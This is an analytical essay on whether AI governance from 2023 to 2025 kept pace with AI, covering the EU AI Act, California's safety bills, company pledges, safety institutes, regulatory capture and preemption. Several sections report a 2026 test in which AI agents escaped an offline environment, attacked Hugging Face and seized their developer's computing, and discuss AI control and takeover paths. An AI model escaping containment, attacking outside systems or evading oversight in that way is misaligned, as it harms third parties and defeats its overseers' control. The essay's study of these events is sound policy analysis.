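# Did AI policymaking from 2023 to 2025 keep pace with AI? The evidence from Brussels, California, company pledges and safety institutes

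## The dispute, the terms and the four test cases

Between 2023 and 2025, governments in Europe and the United States wrote their first rules for general-purpose artificial intelligence models. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can draft text, write software and answer questions on almost any subject, and other firms build them into their own products. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within about a year, the European Union had reworked a pending law to cover such models, the United Kingdom had held a summit on their dangers, and OpenAI was asking governments to license the most powerful ones. Support for regulation later weakened. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of AI rules, describes how the US federal government came to oppose state laws on these models while the international summits turned to investment and adoption.

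In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an offline test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first by a state over the attacks.

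Whether governments responded to rapid advances in AI as they usually do to a new technology is a separate question from whether that response was enough. Governments usually legislate after harm appears, revise the law when the first version disappoints, and leave the courts to deal with whatever the law missed. A slow and partial response to AI would therefore be normal, but it would still be inadequate if the damage came before the revisions.

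Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the more confident view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean minor. They argue that AI does most of its good and harm when people put it to use, and that organisations take decades to adopt new tools, which gives institutions time to adjust. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project reply in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that advanced AI would spread fast once it existed. They also reject the claims that AI progress has strict speed limits and that people can keep AI under control without first getting its aims right.

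Much of the dispute depends on how one measures the speed of AI adoption. Tekla Emborg, in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), counted users: Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million, ChatGPT two months. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to measure hours of use. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working time. Neither measure is much help in judging deliberate attacks. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan grant that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. The Hugging Face attack also fits poorly with their timetable, because it happened during testing, before any question of adoption arose.

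### The terms

*Ordinary governance* means legislation, regulation, standards, liability, courts and public testing bodies working by their usual procedures, without emergency powers or a halt to development. For example, after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers that pause trading. Kapoor and Narayanan contrast this with "extraordinary" intervention, which tends to restrict activity because of harms that have not yet happened, burden people who are not directly responsible for them, and bypass normal procedures through emergency declarations or executive orders. They treat the difference as one of degree. To show how burdensome the extraordinary end can be, they cite the enforcement of nuclear non-proliferation, which has involved inspectors, decades of diplomacy and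 occasional military confrontation.

That scale fits AI law imperfectly. A law that makes developers prepare for disasters nobody has yet seen is precautionary, and it burdens the makers of a tool rather than the people who misuse it. The EU's law and California's are both partly of this kind, but they still count as ordinary governance because elected legislatures passed them in the usual way.

*Lag* means that rules arrive, or take effect, after the systems or risks they address have changed. In the early decades of the motor car, for instance, nobody expected manufacturers to be responsible for safety. The legal scholar Gary Marchant called this the "pacing problem" in 2011. Emborg observes that the gap can be narrowed by speeding up the rules or slowing down the technology. Ordinary governance mostly tries to speed up the rules, though an approval regime such as the one for medical devices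 in the United States also slows adoption. Letting officials amend parts of a law without a fresh vote helps the law adapt sooner but gives elected bodies less say in it.

*Capture* means that the regulated industry bends policy away from the public interest, by weakening rules or shaping them to keep rivals out. From 1938 to 1978, for example, the US Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes and admitted no new major carrier. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives the standard explanation that an industry has more money and more at stake than a scattered public, so regulation drifts towards what the industry wants. It also lists conditions that make the drift worse, including rapid innovation and regulators who know less than the firms they oversee, and AI meets these conditions.

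Capture is easier to allege than to prove, because a rule that companies dislike may also be a bad rule. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the opponents of California's first AI safety bill included both self-interested companies and scholars who thought the government was overstepping its authority. If the text grew weaker after companies lobbied, there is reason to suspect capture, but we still have to ask what the public lost.

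*Preemption* means that a higher level of government displaces the law of a lower one. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it barred states from regulating fares, routes and services so that they could not undo federal deregulation with their own rules, according to the Congressional Research Service. Its report *Federal Preemption* (2019) distinguishes express preemption, where a federal statute or regulation explicitly overrides state law, from implied preemption, where federal rules already occupy the whole field or state law conflicts with them. Supporters of preemption want uniform rules and federal expertise, while opponents value state experiments and the closer accountability of local government.

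Washington has repeatedly tried to override state AI laws, but Congress has passed no statute that does so. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). An executive order against state AI laws followed in December. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws it considered too burdensome, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

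### Frontier models and compute thresholds

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Because the definition moves with the field, it is hard to use in a statute, where developers need to know in advance whether the law will apply to them. A model's capability is hard to predict before it is built, and measuring it afterwards is also difficult. For example, GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam, but Kapoor and Narayanan point out that this shows very little about whether it could practise law.

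Computing power is much easier to count. Training consists of an enormous number of arithmetic operations, each called a FLOP (floating-point operation), and the laws count the total over the whole of training, whatever the speed of the chips. A common rule of thumb estimates that total from the number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts, and the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training text:

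training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens of text takes roughly 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than that carry systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. Increasing both the parameters and the text a little over threefold gives 10^26 FLOP, the figure in President Biden's executive order of 2023. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, uses the same figure and would cover only developers who train models above it, according to Broadband Breakfast.

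A legal line of this sort is called a *compute threshold*, and it serves as a proxy for capability. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost of a given level of performance, so models as capable as those a fixed threshold was meant to cover will eventually fall below it. The EU addresses this by allowing smaller models that pose a systemic risk to be designated directly. American bills, as CSIS notes, often combine a higher compute threshold with a cost or revenue test, which spares small developers and narrows the law's scope.

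### The four cases

The European Union passed a binding law, the AI Act. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, did not define general-purpose AI, and negotiators were still fighting over the most advanced models in the last weeks of 2023. The rules target systemic risks. The Commission's list of these risks, reported in the Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), includes chemical and biological incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Companies can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone under them until 2 August 2026, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's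 first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month.

California's legislature passed a safety bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He commissioned expert advice instead, and a year later he signed a lighter bill, SB 53. *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025), by the law firm Jenner & Block, calls SB 53 the first American law to regulate developers of frontier models. Its purpose is to make those developers disclose how they guard against catastrophic harm.

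Governments wanted assurances about the most dangerous systems without waiting for legislation, so they invited companies to make voluntary promises. Seven American firms made safety pledges at the White House in July 2023, and 20 firms, by CSIS's count, signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024. The companies face no penalty for breaking either set of promises. The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks, which are plans that set out dangerous levels of capability and what the company will do when a model reaches them.

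In November 2023, Britain and the United States also announced public bodies to test advanced models. They are now called the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They were meant to give governments their own knowledge of what the models can do. Neither body can block a release, and both depend on developers for early access. By mid-2026 CAISI had testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CSIS.

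### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | European Commission proposes the AI Act |
| July 2023 | Seven US companies make voluntary safety pledges at the White House |
| November 2023 | UK hosts the first AI Safety Summit; UK and US announce safety institutes |
| May 2024 | AI companies sign the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
| August 2024 | AI Act enters into force |
| September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
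| February and June 2025 | UK, then US, renames its safety institute |
| July 2025 | US Senate votes 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws |
| July 2025 | European Commission publishes the Code of Practice |
| August 2025 | AI Act duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| September 2025 | Governor Newsom signs SB 53 |
| December 2025 | President Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws |
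| March 2026 | White House asks Congress to preempt state AI laws |
| July 2026 | OpenAI models hack Hugging Face during a test |
| August 2026 | Commission gains enforcement powers (2 August) and sends first formal requests for information (late August) |
| November 2026 | California sues OpenAI |

### Why the period matters to the argument over catastrophic risk

Nobody yet knows how to make sure that a very capable AI system does what its makers intend, and people who fear a catastrophe from AI often have this technical problem in mind. Even if researchers solved it, a company in a hurry to beat its rivals might skip the solution, or release a model before anyone had checked it properly.

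Kapoor and Narayanan regard this as an old problem with well-understood remedies. American steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants and early aviation all went through races in which firms cut corners on safety. In each industry, careless firms saved money while their passengers or workers bore the harm, and careful firms gained little because customers could not easily judge safety. The races stopped once inspection, liability and labelling made carelessness expensive for firms. They think self-driving cars have followed this pattern. Cruise, one of the more aggressive developers, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. If AI companies respond to regulation in the same way, competitive races and careless deployment are familiar problems, and the case for expecting catastrophe has to rest mainly on the technical difficulties.

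Their essay also gives a counterexample. Regulators have been slow to act on social media, where harms are hard to trace back to a product and standards have not had a century to develop, as they have in transport. They also accept that regulation could fail if AI were adopted too fast for regulators to step in in time, though in 2025 they had seen no such case in consequential work. In the later essay they were blunter about governments. "We are not great at normal policymaking", they wrote of the United States, and they could find no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which both camps support. Their confidence that ordinary governance would suffice therefore depends on governments practising it well, and the years since 2023 offer some evidence on whether they do.

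If governments do not keep pace with AI, weak institutions are a separate reason to worry, even where the technical problems have solutions. The older cases are discouraging because governments learned slowly. Congress passed a weak steamboat safety law in 1838 and did not pass a stronger one, with a proper inspection service, until 1852. The country could absorb fourteen more years of boiler explosions. The AI Futures Project's forecasters doubt that AI will allow anything like that long. The four test cases cannot settle how much time there is, but they can show how quickly institutions have been learning so far.

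## The case that ordinary institutions are adapting

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are confident in ordinary governance because of how they think inventions come to affect people. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model; firms build products with it; people and organisations decide whether to use those products; and use spreads as working practices, laws and habits change. A sudden advance in capability belongs to the first stage, but they think most of the benefits and harms come with use. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) conclude that policymakers have many chances to intervene between a laboratory result and its consequences, and need not worry much about how fast the research is going.

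### Why adoption takes time

Organisations have to change how they work before they benefit much from a new technology. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned whole plants around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

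Safety concerns slow adoption further. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old, largely because the failures of more complex models are hard to foresee. A tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help detect cases that doctors haven't yet noticed. Approval rules, such as those for medical devices, add to the delay.

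Learning by trial and error can be slow even where it works. The game-playing program AlphaZero surpassed every human at chess after only hours of playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars rely on a similar loop of driving, collecting data and improving, but the process took them more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for real roads.

All this gives institutions time to adapt. Most high-risk industries also have existing rules that apply whether or not a firm uses AI, and American state legislators introduced some 700 AI bills in 2024 alone. In 2026, in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the large effects to take "decades, not months or years".

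Some newer evidence fits this argument less well. Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Half of the downloaded agents were meant for unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. Kapoor and Narayanan could fairly answer that a download is not the same as regular use, let alone use in a hospital. That answer is stronger for effects on productivity than for accidents, since an agent that controls a computer can do damage on its first day.

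### Harm before release

The attack on Hugging Face during testing is a more serious objection, because slow adoption gave institutions no extra time to prepare for it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model that mainly drove the attack as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. The models in the test also lacked the cyber safeguards and automatic review that OpenAI applies to its products.

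Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the agents also took over a large part of the computing infrastructure at OpenAI, their developer, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The agents compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July.

In 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan expected testing to catch this kind of behaviour. Their example was a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws on the way, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with an important decision. In one sense the July test did what they expected, since it exposed the behaviour before release, but it did so by letting the agents attack another company.

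In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) have since conceded that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions. They still favour ordinary remedies. They want liability for companies whose agents cause harm, standards for how AI companies organise themselves, and more investment in *AI control*, meaning technical measures that limit what an agent can do even when it pursues the wrong aim. They think known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

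A company that has released nothing can probably still be held liable. Lawyers in Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) expect most civil claims to depend on proving negligence, meaning that the laboratory failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. After July 2026, laboratories should find it harder to call such an attack unforeseeable. Ramakrishnan, writing in the Yale Journal on Regulation, thinks that tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful injury, including negligence) will largely govern frontier development for now because advance regulation is "anemic".

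However, courts can act only on facts that come to light, and Platformer points out that no rule required OpenAI to publish such a detailed account of the incident. Damages also cannot repair every harm. The 2025 essay itself acknowledged that a very large company might "take down civilization with it", and the company's bankruptcy would not undo that. Liability therefore closes part of the gap, for harms that a company can survive and pay for.

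The two sides also disagree about what the incident means for the future. Kapoor and Narayanan think it supports their view that AI progress is continuous, because the agents misbehaved in public while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks, giving society a useful warning. Paul Christiano, who was head of safety at the US testing body CAISI from 2024 to 2026, sees it as a reason to act at once. According to the introduction to his lectures, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano 2026), he believes the hack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, though the agents did not aim at full control or treat people as obstacles. He expects AI to speed up AI research within a year or two, and thinks developers should probably slow down now. Much of that speedup would happen inside AI laboratories, where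 slow adoption by hospitals and factories would not limit it. Both readings fit the facts of July, and which is right depends largely on whether the next serious incident comes before or after governments have acted on this one.

### Resilience or restriction

Kapoor and Narayanan meant their argument about slow adoption to address only some worries about AI. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson asked, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, whether AI was normal at all. He accepted their account of the labour market but thought that the dangers of cyberattacks and biological weapons justified extraordinary government action. They replied in a second Knight First Amendment Institute essay that jobs and misuse need separate arguments. Jobs change slowly because organisations do, but misuse need not wait for adoption. It depends on the *offence-defence balance*, which is whether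 a new capability helps attackers more than defenders.

One response to misuse is *nonproliferation*, which uses licences, export controls or a ban on open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) to keep powerful models in few hands. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer *resilience*, a term they take from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who use it to mean a system's capacity to deal with harm. In practice, governments and firms would prepare for attacks to make them less likely to succeed and less damaging when they do.

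They argue against nonproliferation because it depends on a single chokepoint. Inspectors can control nuclear weapons to some degree because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent, since the main techniques are widely known, training is getting cheaper, and they estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by months. If a government relied on restriction alone, a leaked model or a cheaper training method would leave the public unprotected.

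Safeguards inside the model are also a weak barrier, in their view, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model lacks. A fraudster and a marketing department might both ask for a persuasive email. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training catch the fraud later, whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

The essay's main evidence that this can work is the history of computer security. When self-replicating programs called worms began to spread across the internet, the lasting defences were better browsers and operating systems, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws. Tools that find software flaws automatically have outperformed people for years. Anyone could download them, but defenders benefited more than attackers, partly because defenders had fuller access to the systems they were testing. The essay acknowledges that the transition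 was rough, that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now. For biological weapons, the equivalent measures include screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which help whether or not the attacker used AI.

In 2026, Hugging Face could not use frontier models from OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself and had to turn to Chinese ones, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted this kind of problem if strong models were kept away from defenders. In June of that year, Matias and Zhang report, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models could power a worm that adapts its strategy as it moves between devices. Controls on the most advanced models would not have stopped such a worm, which supports the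 case against relying on those controls. But the research also shows that attackers can use models already in wide circulation, and nobody has yet shown that defenders gain as much.

People can support resilience without accepting the rest of the theory. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls the picture of AI as a mere tool "deeply wrong" but says the theory's policy conclusions may be correct, because a dangerous technology makes strong defences more urgent.

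### If the threat is misjudged

Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that drastic measures are unwise when the risks are so uncertain. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, but there is no comparable record for AI catastrophes and no precise model of how one would happen. Forecasters' estimates differ by orders of magnitude, so the result of a cost-benefit analysis would depend mostly on whose estimates it used. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend measures that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI turns out to be correct: incident reporting, whistleblower protection, early-warning systems, transparency from developers and more technical expertise in government. Licensing fails this test because, if AI is normal technology, it would concentrate the market, leave safety research to a few companies and restrict people's freedom for reasons that many of them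 reasonably reject.

The argument is persuasive about the measures it recommends, but it does not rule out stronger ones. If nobody can estimate the probability of catastrophe, nobody can show that it is low, and people often accept known drawbacks to avoid an irreversible loss. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that some policies they favour, including open model releases, might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise governments to pursue those policies cautiously and be ready to change course. This advice assumes that governments would notice the need to change in time.

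### How much depends on good government

Resilience requires legislatures to pass laws and provide money, agencies to work together, and someone to get warnings and help to thousands of hospitals, schools and small firms. A restriction on AI companies may need only a presidential order. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute much of the appeal of extraordinary measures to this difference. They also warn that governments that fail to invest in resilience will eventually have to adopt measures that are "more onerous and less effective".

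This view depends only partly on good policymaking. Slow change in the labour market does not require wise policy, and clumsy policy might make it slower still. But the claim that society can cope with misuse does depend on governments doing their work. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of World Bank slides that shares the essay's title, sums up readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track." Whether we are "on track" is a factual question, and the record of governments since 2023 can count as evidence against it. The advice to build resilience could be sound even if governments ignored it.

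Someone who favours restriction could also argue from limited state capacity: if Washington can issue an order but cannot coordinate a dozen agencies, perhaps it should issue the order. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that restrictions provide a few months' delay at most, and that enforcing them for longer would require ever wider controls on what people may publish and build. They accept that brief restrictions could be useful if defenders use the time to prepare.

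### Failed bills as a way of learning

Another argument for optimism is based on how legislatures behave and does not depend on the speed of adoption. On this view, a first attempt at a new kind of law usually fails or reaches too far. The sponsors then return with a narrower version, other governments borrow the parts that seem to work, and lawmakers later find the votes to tighten the rules after an incident. A vetoed bill would therefore be part of how lawmakers learn what is acceptable.

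The second Knight First Amendment Institute essay contains two older examples, although it uses them to warn against overreaction. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed criminalising the distribution of any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The federal government also restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, until court rulings and executive action undid the controls. Both corrections cut back excessive restrictions, so they are weaker evidence that legislatures also strengthen laws that are too weak, as Congress did with its steamboat law after fourteen years.

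AI policy shows signs of the same pattern. California replaced its vetoed bill with a lighter one. The term "loss of control" now appears in that law, in a US Senate bill and in the EU's Code of Practice, according to Apollo Research, a group that studies AI risks, which adds that policymakers still have no shared, usable understanding of the term. In Congress, two representatives had repeatedly met resistance to their proposals to override state AI laws. Their new version would require published safety cases (a developer's argument that its system is safe), incident reports and audits. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* welcomes the change but cautions that it may be too soon to credit the hack for it. But by September, The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* reports, a bipartisan federal safety bill had stalled while states and cities were acting.

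This reading is weak because it can explain almost any outcome. A bill's passage can be taken as evidence that institutions work, and its failure as evidence that they are learning. The reading is worth testing only if it implies that the narrower law still addresses the danger that prompted the original, and that governments strengthen the law after an incident rather than just proposing to.

### What the optimistic view predicts

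Kapoor and Narayanan do not make forecasts for the four cases, but their arguments imply some. For the EU, they would expect duties to disclose information and report incidents to be more useful than any duty to foresee how others will misuse a model, since developers cannot know every setting where their models will be used. The institutional argument also implies that officials should be able to update the Code of Practice and the compute threshold before new models make them outdated. Rules that stay fixed while models change, or that go unenforced for years, would be evidence against the optimists.

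They would not regard the veto of SB 1047 as a failure. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, they object only to safety laws they see as overly aggressive, and they cite this bill as an example. They should expect that a narrower law built on transparency will give officials information they would otherwise lack, that other states will copy it, and that California will be able to use it when something goes wrong. The prediction fails if the compromise removed the provisions that would have mattered in July 2026.

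The view has already shifted on voluntary commitments. The 2025 essay predicted that market forces would give companies enough reason to be careful in many cases, with regulation to fill the gaps. After the concession of September 2026, a fair version of the view predicts that companies will keep promises when a breach would be visible and expensive, but neglect some of the others, which legislators will then turn into legal duties.

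Government safety institutes fit the theory best, because Kapoor and Narayanan want officials to have more expertise and better evidence, neither of which requires the power to block releases. The institutes should therefore be able to show that their tests led developers to fix faults and governments to write or change rules.

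## The case that they are failing: lag, capture and preemption

Critics who think ordinary governance is failing at AI complain that rules arrive too late, that the industry shapes them in its own favor, and that higher levels of government override them. These problems have different causes, and fixing one can make another worse. For example, an agency that can rewrite its rules without a new statute may keep up with the technology, but lobbyists then have fewer people to persuade.

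### Rules that come too early or too late

Legislatures cannot solve the pacing problem just by starting sooner. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government can easily change its course, but nobody yet knows which harms to prevent. By the time the harms are obvious, firms have invested and customers depend on the product, so change is slow and expensive. This problem is now called *Collingridge's dilemma*. As an example, Collingridge recalled that a British royal commission in the early days of motoring thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

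A fixed compute threshold in AI law can cover too few models or too many. Lawmakers chose thresholds for training compute before developers turned to *reasoning models*, which gain much of their skill from additional trial-and-error training after the language model is built. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) points out that many of those thresholds would have missed the new models, even though these were plainly among the most capable of their time. He adds that a fixed threshold covers more models as the field advances, and eventually catches small firms that may be unable to comply. Ball would rather regulate the companies at the frontier than their models, which developers now update almost weekly.

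Correcting a rule later is hard too. *Law Proofing the Future* describes how American agencies must go through so many procedures and reviews to change a rule that they often issue informal guidance instead, which makes them less accountable to the public. The article proposes leaving new technology mostly to old, general law on fraud, contracts and negligence. Such law does not go out of date because it names no technology, but it avoids the dilemma only where courts can remedy the harm afterwards.

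A legislature could also pass a rule early and delay its effect. *Automated Compliance* (2026), a working paper from the research group LawAI, proposes rules that take effect only once AI tools can do the compliance work, which would reduce the harm from legislating too soon. Someone would still have to judge when the tools were good enough, which takes knowledge that governments lack early on. Officials may also not be ready to apply a law once it passes. The EU has postponed part of the AI Act by 16 months, which eTrade for all, a trade and development platform, takes as evidence of a gap between regulatory ambition and capacity.

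### Where American bills stall

Two papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading AI research conference, measured how far American AI bills get. One of them, *The Bottleneck in AI Governance* by Khan, Akengin and colleagues, analysed 1,419 bills from all 50 states between 2017 and 2026. The volume of bills grew more than 35-fold over that period, but most never reached a vote of a full chamber. The researchers used a two-stage "hurdle" model to separate what gets a bill to a vote from what then turns it into law. They identified referral to a specialist committee as the main barrier before the vote, and support from both parties as the decisive factor after it. States enacted AI laws at eight times the federal rate.

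North Carolina's House Bill 934 stalled without being voted down. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI governance, traces the bill through one committee in April 2025 and another in May to a third, on election law, where it stayed.

Committees can also help. *Regulating AI* (2026) cites earlier research in which states that had set up AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. Many of those committees exist to hold hearings and publish reports, which give legislators expertise they lack. This role differs from deciding which bills reach the floor, so the two findings are compatible.

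The other conference paper, *Position: Bridge the Gaps between AI Development and Regulation*, reports that only 4.23% of US AI bills introduced from 2017 to 2025 reached a terminal outcome. A poster by Khan, Rushdi and Akengin, apparently an earlier version of the same work, describes the method. They sorted 150 federal bills from Congress's website by where each one stopped, and counted a bill as finished if Congress had passed or rejected it. Committees held 89 of the bills, 26 saw no action after introduction, 14 expired and 13 were waiting on a legislative calendar. Congress passed three, none of them on AI safety, and rejected one.

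Four bills out of 150 is 2.7%, not 4.23%, and the categories add up to only 146, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The poster's comparison with all bills in Congress, whose rate it puts at 6.25%, matters more. Taking both percentages at face value, AI bills fell short of the usual rate by about three bills in 150. Congress has neglected AI much as it neglects most subjects.

*From Proposals to Enactment*, the earlier version, also claims in its abstract that bills with more sponsors made less progress. The evidence is weak because the number of sponsors was the only one of 12 predictors to reach statistical significance, in a sample where four bills came to an end.

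Counts of state AI laws depend heavily on what one includes. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) puts the number enacted in 2025 at roughly 100. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) counted 219 bills signed that year, but added that only a few dozen of the thousand or more proposals would have substantially regulated AI companies. Some of the rest set up task forces or allocated money.

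The easier state AI bills pass more often. In *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) sorted 386 bills by theme, using data up to October 2025. Legislatures had passed 38.6% of the bills on responsible governance, which the researchers think are mostly uncontroversial proposals for building institutions, and 15.5% of those on transparency and trust. Another 80% of the transparency and trust bills were still pending.

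A low pass rate is therefore weak evidence of lag. Legislatures discard most bills on every subject, and one good law may do more than a hundred proposals. States can also move quickly once a harm is familiar. In 2025 only California and New York, both under Democratic control, enacted laws on companion chatbots, programs designed to act as a friend or partner. By mid-2026 another 14 states had passed such laws or similar ones, eight of them under full Republican control, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026). But those laws dealt with products people were already using, so they are little evidence of how fast a legislature can act on dangers it has not yet seen.

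### Two opposite worries about capture

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in 1971 that industries generally seek out regulation and that it mainly benefits them. Government can do things for established firms that they cannot do alone, above all keep competitors out, as the American airline board did for 40 years. A licence to train powerful AI models could work the same way if OpenAI could afford the paperwork and a start-up could not.

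Many critics of the AI industry worry about the opposite, that companies will use their influence to get weak rules, generous exemptions or no rules at all. Both worries are reasonable, but someone who holds both can describe any law as the result of industry capture, whether it is strict enough to protect big firms from rivals or lenient enough to protect them from the government.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as harm to the public interest caused by industry influence. This excludes bad laws that no company lobbied for, which are failures of another kind, as well as good laws that companies wanted.

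To find out how influence works, the researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. None was working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Each anonymous conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes and began with the goals of regulation. The interviewer then showed a list of possible channels of influence and asked which ones mattered most in AI policy. The experts named these most often:

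| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Frame the debate, for instance by warning that regulation would lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby in private meetings, at dinners and through trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund university research and supply the computing power it needs |
| Information management | 9 | Withhold facts about their models, or publicise only flattering ones |
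| Status | 7 | Use their prestige and technical reputation to make officials more receptive |
| Media capture | 7 | Influence the press, which in turn influences policymakers |

These numbers measure which channels experts thought important after seeing a list, not how often each channel changed a law. Most experts did not believe capture had already happened in the United States, though many were uneasy about the industry's influence.

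Most of them feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those were doubtful. One thought that legal barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. The other said that AI firms had not yet succeeded commercially and so had no market position to defend, a reason that would stop applying as sales grew.

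A former congressional staffer described a case that raises both worries. A large company may want its existing practices written into law because it would have to spend little more to comply, while its competitors would have to reach the same standard. Such a law could burden smaller firms yet be too weak to change what the leading firms do. To judge it, one would have to know whether the practice was worth requiring.

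Kapoor and Narayanan recommend more technical expertise in government, as do Wei and colleagues. But Wei and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that companies sometimes help pay for technical staff in government, and the former staffer thought that more expertise in congressional offices made the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. Industry influence could explain that effect, or staff could have noticed that a proposal would not work.

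Later research has the same difficulty separating influence from harm. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examines news coverage around major AI events. It identifies 27 established patterns of corporate capture, similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles are a good source of evidence for attempts at influence, but they rarely establish what a law would have contained without those attempts.

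Legislators disagree about the industry's role. One interviewed for *Between Niti and Nyaya* described the industry as "begging for guardrails", while another warned of the "enormous influence" of the large model providers. Denford and colleagues suspect that powerful technology firms help stall bills in rich, Democratic-leaning states. But they also find that fewer AI bills fail in states with a strong business environment, and suggest that industry experts help legislators improve their drafts.

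### What companies tell regulators in public

Legal scholars call it *information capture* when well-funded participants gain an advantage by supplying more technical material than anyone else can match. This form of capture leaves written evidence in the public comments that US federal agencies usually have to invite and consider when they plan a rule.

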